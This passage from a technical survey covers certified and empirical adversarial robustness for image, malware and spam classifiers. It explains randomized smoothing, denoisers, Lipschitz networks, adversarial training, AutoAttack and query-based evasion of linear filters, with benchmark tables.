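The second step needs fresh samples because the first step selects the label with the most votes, and a label can get the most votes partly by chance. Reusing those votes would bias the estimate upward.

The bound in the third step, p̲, comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the probability of a vote for the class at which k or more votes out of n would occur with probability exactly α. If the true probability were lower, that many votes would be even less likely. With 180 votes out of 200, p̲ is about 0.818 and the radius is 0.91σ. With 90,000 out of 100,000, the share is the same but p̲ rises to about 0.897 and the radius to 1.26σ. With 200 votes in total, a class needs at least 123 to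 get a certificate.

If all n votes agree, the lower bound on p solves p̲ⁿ = α, so p̲ = α^(1/n), which is still below 1. The certified radius therefore has a ceiling that depends only on σ, n and α, however robust the classifier is. The table gives this ceiling for α = 0.001.

| Votes, all for the same class | Lower bound on p | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 200 | 0.966 | 1.83σ |
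| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Going from 200 votes to 100,000 takes 500 times as much computation and roughly doubles the largest radius that can be certified. Li, for example, certifies network traffic with 200 votes, and with σ = 0.25 no certified radius could exceed about 0.46 at this error rate.

The error rate α applies separately to every run and every input, including one that an attacker has chosen. A certificate shows that the label is stable, not that it is correct. If an attacker moves an image well past the boundary, the altered image may get a wrong label with a large radius. But if the received image has radius R and the attacker moved it by less than R, the original lies inside the certified ball and gets the same label.

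A defender who needs only a label, not a certificate, can use far fewer votes. Cohen and colleagues describe a second procedure that returns the leading class if it is significantly ahead of the runner-up and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, this took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 votes, compared with 110 seconds for a full certificate. It abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain more often without leaving the certified ball, because a change slightly shorter than R may leave the vote almost tied. The theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier's label stays the same within the ball, but not that a finite sample will be enough to identify that label.

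### Training the base classifier on noise

The theorem holds for any f, but R is large only if f usually classifies x correctly under heavy noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224 × 224 colour photograph has a typical length of about 194, roughly a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify. Images this noisy are very different from the training data of a network trained only on clean photographs.

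Cohen and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the training images at the same scale as the smoothing noise. *Black-box Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Smoothing a network trained without this noise certified only 4% of images at radius 0.5 and reduced clean accuracy to 12%. Training with the noise raised these figures to 52% and 70%.

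A larger σ adds more noise, which raises the ceiling on the radius but destroys more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows both effects on ImageNet with 10,000 votes. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 34.8% at radius 1.5, then dropped to zero at radius 2, because the ceiling is 3.20 × 0.5 = 1.6. With σ = 1, it was only 47.8% at radius 0.5 but 24.0% at radius 2.

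The best σ also differs from image to image. Sun and colleagues prove that the defender may choose σ separately for each input, provided the choice stays the same throughout the certified ball. To ensure this, they use one smoothed classifier to pick σ and a second to pick the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and the two procedures share the permitted error. On ImageNet, the method beat the best earlier scheme for varying σ at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but a fixed σ of 0.5 scored higher at each of those radii. The method did better than the fixed setting only from radius 2, where it certified 17.0% of images.

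### Protecting a model that the defender can only query

Retraining is impossible if the base classifier belongs to someone else, such as a cloud provider. Salman and colleagues instead place a denoiser D, a network that removes noise from images, in front of the fixed classifier. The smoothed classifier then takes its vote over f(D(x + η)).

The denoiser has to produce images that f labels correctly, which may not be the ones that look most like the original. Salman and colleagues therefore train it so that f gives the denoised image the same label as it gave the original. This training uses gradients computed through f, which requires full access to f. When they can only query f, they train the denoiser against substitute classifiers and rely on it also working with f.

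The denoiser worked almost as well with query access as with full access. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, it raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 4% to 31% with query access and to 33% with full access. The network trained on noise reached 52%. The researchers also wrapped commercial image classifiers from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai in the same way.

The term "black-box" in this work describes the defender's access to the base classifier, not the attacker's. Smoothing needs only the labels that f gives to noisy copies of the input, so a defender with only query access can still compute a certificate. The certificate holds against a white-box attacker who knows f, D and σ, provided the attacker does not know the noise that the defender will draw. The defender therefore has to draw fresh noise for every input. A certificate based on 100,000 votes takes 100,000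 queries to the service for a single image, while many of the attacks in the previous section need a few thousand or fewer.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise. Such a model takes as input a noisy image of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·η₁, where η₁ is standard Gaussian noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. The defender picks the noise level where (1 − a)/a = σ², multiplies the noisy input by √a and runs the model once.

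Image generation normally takes hundreds of such steps, but here a single step gave better accuracy and took less computation. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step already has all the available information about the original, and that further steps add random detail that may be wrong. They certified 71.1% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method, using a publicly available diffusion model and classifier without retraining either.

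### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

When Cohen and colleagues published their theorem in 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Its best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%. The next table compares this result with some of the strongest later ones. Every figure is a percentage of test images, and the columns are Euclidean radii.

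| ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The third row comes from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025). They train a single network to represent noisy and clean versions of an image in the same way, which removes the need for a separate denoiser. With 10,000 votes, their standard model certified an image in 6 seconds, compared with almost four minutes for the diffusion method on the same hardware. They report an average gain of 5.3 percentage points over the diffusion method, but they compared against their own rerun of it with a smaller classifier. That rerun reached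 61.0% at radius 0.5, while the original reached 71.1%. Compared with the original figures, their larger model scores lower at radii 0.5 and 1. It scores two or three points higher at 1.5 and 2, but that difference is within the sampling error for a test on 500 images.

The results on CIFAR-10 show a similar pattern.

| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
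| Carlini and colleagues, 2022, with fine-tuning | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 73.4 | 61.4 | 48.0 | 39.2 |

Most rows in these tables combine results from several classifiers, because researchers usually try three values of σ and report the best result at each radius. A defender has to deploy a classifier with a single σ. The row for Sun and colleagues is an exception, since the same system produced all four figures.

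*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a further improvement on both datasets. The shift arises because the diffusion model misestimates the noise it should remove, and the method trains the classifier to tolerate the resulting errors. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 82.0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1, but measures distance as the sum of the changes to all values. A ball of radius 1 in that distance lies inside the Euclidean ball of radius 1, so it is easier to certify. The method also replaces part of the sampling with a linear approximation of the network. For both reasons, its figures should not be ranked with the others.

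Certified accuracy can also be high for a classifier that ignores its input. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier which always gives the same answer has a valid certificate at every radius. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, such a classifier scores 10%. If 90% of the files in a collection are benign, a detector that always answers "benign" would have a certified accuracy of 90% and catch no malware. Readers therefore need to see clean accuracy alongside certified accuracy and, for detectors, a separate result on malicious inputs.

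### Certificates that need no sampling

Deterministic certificates need no votes and carry no chance of error, but the defender must know the model's parameters. One family uses bound propagation, the layer-by-layer method from the first section. For a layer that computes Wz + b, Melis and colleagues use a rule that Gowal and colleagues proposed. If each input value lies within r of a centre μ, the outputs lie within |W|r of Wμ + b, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed.

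The ranges become too wide because this rule treats the values as independent. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, one layer makes two copies of it, and the next subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the rule gives a range of −2 to 2. Such errors accumulate in a deep network.

Verifiers can tighten the bounds by splitting the perturbation set into parts and proving each part separately. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for attackers who may change any five pixels by any amount. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so the method tries to prove many sets safe at once and splits a group only when the bound fails to prove it safe. In tests on 13 small networks, it settled 87.2% of the candidate cases for fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier verifier. The proofs have no statistical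 error, but the networks classify handwritten digits, items of clothing and CIFAR-10 images, which are far simpler than ImageNet photographs.

Lipschitz networks scale better. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance its input moves. If the sign of such a function f(x) decides between two classes, no change to x shorter than |f(x)|/K can flip the label. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a bound for the whole network, but it is usually far too large to be useful. Designers therefore build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so that each layer has a constant of 1.

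*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained such networks with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, it certified 41.2% of images at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) and 22.4% at radius 1. Its best CIFAR-10 model certified 81.7% at radius 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). Each certificate takes one pass through the network and holds with certainty.

Smoothing still certifies more images than Lipschitz networks do. The diffusion method reached 65.5% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, so it must certify at least that share at 0.42, ten points above the Lipschitz network. At radius 1 on ImageNet, it certified 54.3%, more than twice the Lipschitz figure. The two approaches are similar in principle, despite the difference in how much computation they need. If p(x) is the probability that f gives the noisy input the label A, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, which gives a second proof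 of the smoothing theorem. Averaging over noise thus limits how fast the vote can change for any base network, while a Lipschitz network has to satisfy the limit in every layer.

### Proxy certificates

The main drawback of smoothing is the amount of computation it requires. *RRISE* (2026) puts the processor time for certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with 100,000 votes each, at over 1,500 hours, and proposes training a second model to estimate the radius instead. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, proposed a test that takes less computation and has its own guarantee, which they call a proxy certificate.

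The proxy adds noise to the input once, runs the model and approves the prediction if the score for the predicted class is above a threshold λ. To set λ, the defender collects n unlabelled images like those the system will receive and runs the full smoothing certificate on each. Only images that fail the full certificate could lead to a false approval. If m of these pass the proxy test, λ is acceptable when

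(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ ).

Here r is the radius the defender wants to cover, and α is the permitted rate of false approvals, which Zargarbashi and colleagues set at 5%. The right-hand side has the same form as the expression in the smoothing proof. It is smaller than α because an attacker may choose a change that makes the proxy more likely to approve.

With σ = 0.5 and 500 calibration images, the formula allows m = 12 at a radius of 0.14 but only m = 1 at a radius of 0.5. At 0.75, the right-hand side is about 0.0008, below 1/501, so no useful threshold qualifies. A more compute-intensive version, which samples heavily during calibration, reaches that radius.

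On ImageNet at radius 0.14, a full certificate with 2,000 runs of the model approved 70.1% of images. The proxy approved 56.1% with 51 runs, 50 of which were used to choose the label. At radius 0.5, the gap was wider, with approval rates of 54.7% for the full certificate and 29.0% for the proxy. The defender can also use the proxy as a first check and run the full certificate only when the proxy rejects an image. At radius 0.14, this raised the approval rate to 72.4% but reduced the number of runs only from 2,000 to 829.

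The proxy needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. For any input, an ordinary smoothing certificate is false with probability at most 0.1%, and the only source of error is the random noise. The proxy's 5% limit on errors is an average over future inputs and possible calibration sets. If a service receives 10,000 images, the guarantee allows an expected 500 to be approved after an attacker has flipped their labels, and all 500 could belong to one rare class. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can exceed 5% within particular classes, and recommend the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

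The guarantee also assumes that the inputs, before any tampering, resemble the calibration images. It covers an attacker who alters each image within the radius, but not one who also chooses which images to start from. Malware authors and spammers do choose their starting points, and with enough queries they can search for ones on which the proxy fails.

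## What does adversarial training achieve without a guarantee?

In adversarial training, the defender alters the training inputs so that the current model fails on them, then trains the model on the altered inputs. The finished classifier runs once per input, whereas a smoothed classifier runs hundreds or thousands of times. On standard image benchmarks, it also withstands known attacks on more images than any method can certify, but there is no proof that it will withstand a new attack.

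### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to make the loss L(θ, x, y) small on average. The loss measures how badly the model does on an input x with label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the correct class a high probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each input with the highest loss anywhere in its perturbation set:

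min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x′, y) ].

The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model against that attack. If the true inner maximum is low enough for some input, no allowed change to that input can fool the model. Computing the maximum would therefore provide a guarantee for that input, but this is generally infeasible for a large network.

The worst change to an input is easy to find for a linear classifier. The toy detector from the earlier sections has the score 2x₁ − x₂, so the input (0.5, 0.2) scores 0.8 and gets the label "malicious". The worst change lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which reduces the score by 3ε. With ε = 0.2 the score drops to 0.2 and the label stays the same, but with ε = 0.3 it drops to −0.1 and the label flips.

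Common training methods correct the weights for a malicious example by adding a multiple of the input to the weights. If the multiple is 0.4, ordinary training adds 0.4 × (0.5, 0.2), while adversarial training at ε = 0.3 uses the worst-case input and adds 0.4 × (0.2, 0.5).

| | Weights | Score on the original input | Worst score at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (2, −1) | 0.80 | −0.10 |
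| After an ordinary update | (2.2, −0.92) | 0.916 | −0.02 |
| After an adversarial update | (2.08, −0.8) | 0.88 | 0.016 |

Only the adversarial update makes the input safe, but it raises the score on the unaltered input by less than the standard update does. A similar tradeoff in large networks lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Projected gradient descent

For neural networks, Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack. It starts at a random point in the ball of allowed changes and repeats the step

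xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Sgn keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every pixel value moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π moves any value that has left the ball back to the nearest allowed one. In the toy example with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the score falls from 0.8 at the original input to 0.5 and then 0.2, after which the projection cancels any further step. PGD finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier, but a network's loss has many peaks, and PGD may stop at one that isn't the highest.

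The defender then updates the parameters using the altered input. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that this update lowers the worst-case loss if the altered input is a true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked inputs still fell steadily during training.

To see how much PGD might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. It ended at many different points, but their losses were almost equal, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss. They also acknowledged that isolated inputs with much higher loss could exist where such attacks would rarely find them.

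The attack used in training has to be strong. A network trained against an attack that takes a single large gradient step learned to handle the narrow set of images this attack produces, but still failed against PGD. The network also has to be large enough, since some small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used seven attack steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, so each training update needed about eight passes through the network instead of one. Clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 45.8%. Transfer attacks reduced accuracy less, to 64.2% when the attacker ran PGD on a separately trained copy of the defended network and to 86.0% when the copy had ordinary training. An attacker who can't query the target therefore gains almost nothing from an ordinary substitute,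 but an adversarially trained one is still useful.

### Gradient masking

The highest loss PGD finds may be below the true maximum, so the robustness it measures is only an upper bound on the true robustness. A large overestimate is often due to gradient masking, which stalls PGD but not random search.

Multiplying the toy detector's score by 100, which leaves every label unchanged, shows how it arises. The input (0.5, 0.2) now scores 80, and if the model converts scores to probabilities in the usual way, the probability of "benign" is about 10⁻³⁵. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to that probability, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, so PGD stays where it started. An attacker who changes each feature by 0.3 and submits (0.2, 0.5) will still see the label flip.

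*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced gradient masking in published defences to three design features. Some defences included a step without a usable derivative, such as rounding. Others randomised the input or the network, which made any single gradient unreliable. Others ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Against the first group, an attacker can run the defence normally but replace the step with a similar smooth function when computing gradients. Against randomised defences, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

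"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

A query-only attack is a simple check on a gradient attack. A white-box attacker can run any query-only attack on a private copy of the model, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best query-only one. If a query-only attack finds errors that a gradient attack missed, the gradient attack was too weak, and gradient masking is a likely cause. The result is less informative when the query-only attack finds fewer errors, because it may just have run out of queries.

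### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built this check into a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if all four fail on it:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when progress has stopped.
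- APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed limit.
- Square Attack, the random search described earlier, uses 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The DLR loss addresses the scaling problem in the toy example. In its basic form, it divides the margin between the correct class and the best wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and reverses the sign. If the correct class scores 5 and the other two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 doesn't change the loss, so inflating the scores no longer makes the gradient vanish.

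Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 published models without random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original researchers had reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that three of the models still classified correctly, at a limit of about 8/255.

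| Model | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Controlling Neural Level Sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

Gradient attacks beat Square Attack on the first model, as expected when gradients are not seriously masked. On the second, cross-entropy gradients vanished almost everywhere, so APGD-CE found almost no errors while Square Attack found many. Switching to the DLR loss fixed the gradient attack. The third model keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes its output jump as the input changes. Square Attack beat every gradient attack on this model. The original paper had reported 52.4%.

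Masking can also be mild. On an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, also from Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.6%, while the best gradient attack reduced it to 90.6%. A small advantage for the query attack is a reason to test further, but it doesn't prove that the defence is worthless.

The first row also shows roughly how much a defender gains by keeping the model secret. The classifier keeps nine points more accuracy against Square Attack, limited to 5,000 queries, than against the full set of attacks. On an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier with a perturbation limit of 4/255, accuracy was 46.8% under Square Attack and 27.6% under the full set. These gaps are for one algorithm at one query budget, and a better query attack could close them.

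### What the best models achieve

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and lists a lower robust accuracy when a stronger attack is known. It excludes randomised defences and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these often only obstruct gradient attacks. It therefore omits the usual smoothed classifiers, which are randomised.

As of April 2026, the leading model in the CIFAR-10 ranking for changes of up to 8/255 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. An ordinary network scored 94.78% and 0%. The leading model dates from 2024 and used 300 million synthetic images in training, compared with the 50,000 real training images in CIFAR-10. Four entries that share the WideResNet-70-16 architecture show how much such data helps.

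| Synthetic training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million, from a better image generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The 2023 model used half as many images as its predecessor and did better, so data quality seems to matter as well as quantity, although the training methods also differed. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that research on scaling also suggests quality matters, and that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too. These images violate the condition that every image in the perturbation set should keep its label, so a perfect score at 8/255 may not be a sensible goal.

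A better attack can lower even recent robustness scores. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's features, first scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and would have ranked first in the table. An attack that replaced the suppression step with a smooth approximation, as Athalye and colleagues recommend, reduced this to 73.10%. The score of k-Winners-Take-All fell further, from 18.50% to 7.40%, when evaluators restarted Square Attack 30 times and added another run of APGD-CE.

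One model on the leaderboard has a proven lower bound on its robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, and its certified accuracy is 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. Nobody knows how far the leading model's true robust accuracy lies below 73.71%. At this perturbation size, the defender has to choose between a model with a modest robust accuracy that is almost certain and one with a much higher figure supported only by tests against past attacks.

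The gap is smaller for a Euclidean limit of 0.5. At that limit, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is 87.28%, from another MeanSparse model, while the diffusion method in the previous section reached a certified accuracy of 65.5%.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Comparing the leading CIFAR-10 model with RobustBench's ordinary network understates the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. The gap is only one point, but the ordinary network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic data, and the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The table gives the average loss in percentage points. The third column includes only models for which Bunzel found a published result for an ordinary network of the same architecture.

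| Dataset and limit | Models | Loss against the same architecture | Loss of the ten most robust models against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The third column better measures the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, but it averages over models from as early as 2018 and covers only nine or ten models in two of the rows. The last column shows the tradeoff for someone who could deploy any classifier, and it includes differences in architecture. The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, the model with the highest AutoAttack score reached 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, at half the pixel limit used for CIFAR-10. It also uses MeanSparse, so the robust figure may be too high. Bunzel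 notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, and stronger ones may exist elsewhere.

Combining an ordinary network with a robust one can recover clean accuracy. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) takes a weighted average of their class probabilities. This works because the robust network tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If the robust network has a weight of 0.75, the ordinary network cannot change the prediction while the robust network's top class leads every other class by more than one third in probability. When the robust network is unsure, the ordinary one determines the prediction, and it is usually right on unaltered images.

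Bai and colleagues also train a network to adjust the weights when it detects an attack. On CIFAR-100 they reached 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy. The leading model on RobustBench for that dataset has 75.22% and 42.66%, so the combination gains about ten points of clean accuracy and loses about four points of robust accuracy. Detection also adds a risk, because the researchers show only that the adjusting network resists the types of attack it trained on.

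### Training examples that no real file could produce

All these results concern small changes to pixels, and training on one perturbation set gives only limited protection outside it. Athalye and colleagues note that this limit applies even to images when the attacker switches to a different distance measure. Defenders have a further problem with programs and network traffic, because PGD can quickly produce altered feature vectors but many correspond to no real object, and building real altered objects is slow.

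In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which are quick to generate, protects models against realistic attacks. They used seven datasets across text classification, botnet detection and Windows malware detection. In each area, they trained some models on unrealistic examples and others on the same number of realistic ones, then attacked both with a realistic attack. The table shows how long one example took to generate.

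| Area | Unrealistic attack | Realistic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | TextFooler, 0.7 s |
| Botnet traffic | PGD, 0.12 s | FENCE, 0.95 s |
| Malware | PGD, 0.002 s | AIMED, 45.3 s |

TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, FENCE keeps dependent traffic features consistent, and AIMED edits the program file itself. PGD would take 20 seconds to generate 10,000 malware examples, while AIMED would take more than five days.

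For botnet traffic, training on PGD examples protected the detector effectively against the FENCE attack. For text, the benefit was limited. For malware, training on examples that take little compute to generate did not protect against the AIMED attack, even when more of them were generated.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing where the attacks move an input. They measured the angle between the realistic and unrealistic changes, and how far each attack moved the input relative to its distance from the nearest correctly classified example of the target class. For traffic, both kinds of attack moved inputs in similar directions and by similar amounts. For malware, PGD moved inputs in different directions from the realistic attack and over a much shorter distance.

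The toy detector shows why distance matters. Suppose its attacker cannot lower x₁ without breaking the program but can raise x₂ freely by adding harmless content. Before training, the input (0.5, 0.2) evades detection once x₂ passes 1. After the adversarial update at ε = 0.3, the score is 1.04 − 0.8x₂, so x₂ has to pass 1.3. The attacker has to add more harmless content, but doing so takes little effort.

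### Adversarial training for malware detectors

One alternative is to train on real altered programs, despite the effort this takes. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) does this for detectors that read a program's bytes directly, using attacks that preserve what the program does. The project's report, CPS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023), summarises the results. Simply adding transformed programs to the training data did not stop the strongest attacks. Training with a generic gradient-guided method from other areas with discrete inputs helped. Training with a lower-effort version of the attack that the detector would later face also helped in most cases.

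In the best case, adversarial training cut the success rate of one leading attack from 90% to 5%. Training against some attacks also improved resistance to others, which matters because a defender can't know which attack a malware author will use. Still, the 5% applies only to an attack the researchers already had, and an attacker with a new transformation could succeed more often.

The time needed for adversarial training remained an obstacle. In a follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues point out that the defender needs large numbers of altered programs both to train a detector and to test it. They revisited a faster method, Greedy-training, which uses no adversarial examples. It had shown some promise in earlier work but was far less effective than adversarial training.

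Some later research has not tested detectors on real files. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) reports that attacks succeeded 28.6% of the time against an adversarially trained detector using EMBER, a standard set of 2,381 features extracted from Windows programs. The paper's own defence, which rounds feature values more coarsely when the model is unsure, let 34.4% of attacks succeed but needed much less computation.

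Every attack in that comparison followed gradients and altered feature vectors, not programs. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi take the defence's consistent results across these attacks as a sign of genuine robustness. But they also suggest that the defence does well against one attack because rounding disrupts the gradient, which is how gradient masking can arise. They checked for masking by passing gradients through the rounding step and by using adaptive gradient attacks, but a query-only attack would have tested the defence without relying on gradients.

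## Does limiting an attacker to queries itself give a guarantee?

Adversarial training comes with no proof, and an ordinary certificate has to hold even against an attacker who knows the whole model. Limiting queries could give a proven guarantee against a weaker attacker if someone proved that no attacker can find an error within, say, 1,000 queries. Some theorists have designed attacks that always succeed within a certain number of queries, which rules out a guarantee for that many queries or more. Others have proved lower bounds on the number of queries every successful attacker needs, and only these bounds protect a defender. The known lower bounds are either far below the query budgets of practical attacks or apply to goals that a real attacker doesn't need to achieve.

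### The cheapest evasion of a linear classifier

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, posed the problem in terms of cost. A spammer has an ideal message xᴬ that the filter flags, and every change makes the message less effective. The cost of sending x instead is

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|,

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i. Removing the product's name, for example, costs more than removing most other words. The attacker knows the features, has one flagged and one benign example, and can query any combination of feature values. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that the classifier labels benign. Lowd and Meek ask whether an attacker can always get within a factor k of this minimum using polynomially many queries. This means that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write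 down the classifier and the two examples.

An attacker can succeed against linear classifiers with continuous features for any k above 1. The attacker starts from the flagged example and changes its features one by one to match the benign example. At some step the label flips, and the attacker searches for the boundary from there. The attacker then measures how far each feature has to move to cross the boundary, which reveals the relative weights.

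A minimum-cost evasion changes only the feature with the largest weight per unit of cost. The toy detector from the earlier sections has the score 2x₁ − x₂, which is 0.7 for the input (0.6, 0.5). The attacker can bring the score to zero by lowering x₁ by 0.35 or raising x₂ by 0.7. If both features have a cost of 1 per unit, changing x₁ has the lower total cost. If the cost for x₁ rises to 3 per unit, changing x₁ has a total cost of 1.05, so changing x₂ is better at 0.7.

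Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, are harder to analyse. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature ever affects the label is NP-complete. An attacker can evade the filter without knowing which features do. Starting from the benign message, the attacker undoes one difference from the ideal message at a time, or replaces two differences with a single new one, as long as the filter still lets the result through. If all changes count equally, the message left when no such step remains has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a benign message existed with fewer than half as many, its most useful change would do more to get the message past the filter than the two least useful changes in the current message combined, so the attacker could make another swap.

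Lowd and Meek tried an optimised version of this attack on two linear spam filters, which they had trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. They ran it 1,000 times in each setting.

| Filter and words the attacker may change | Median number of changes | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
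| Maximum entropy, 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
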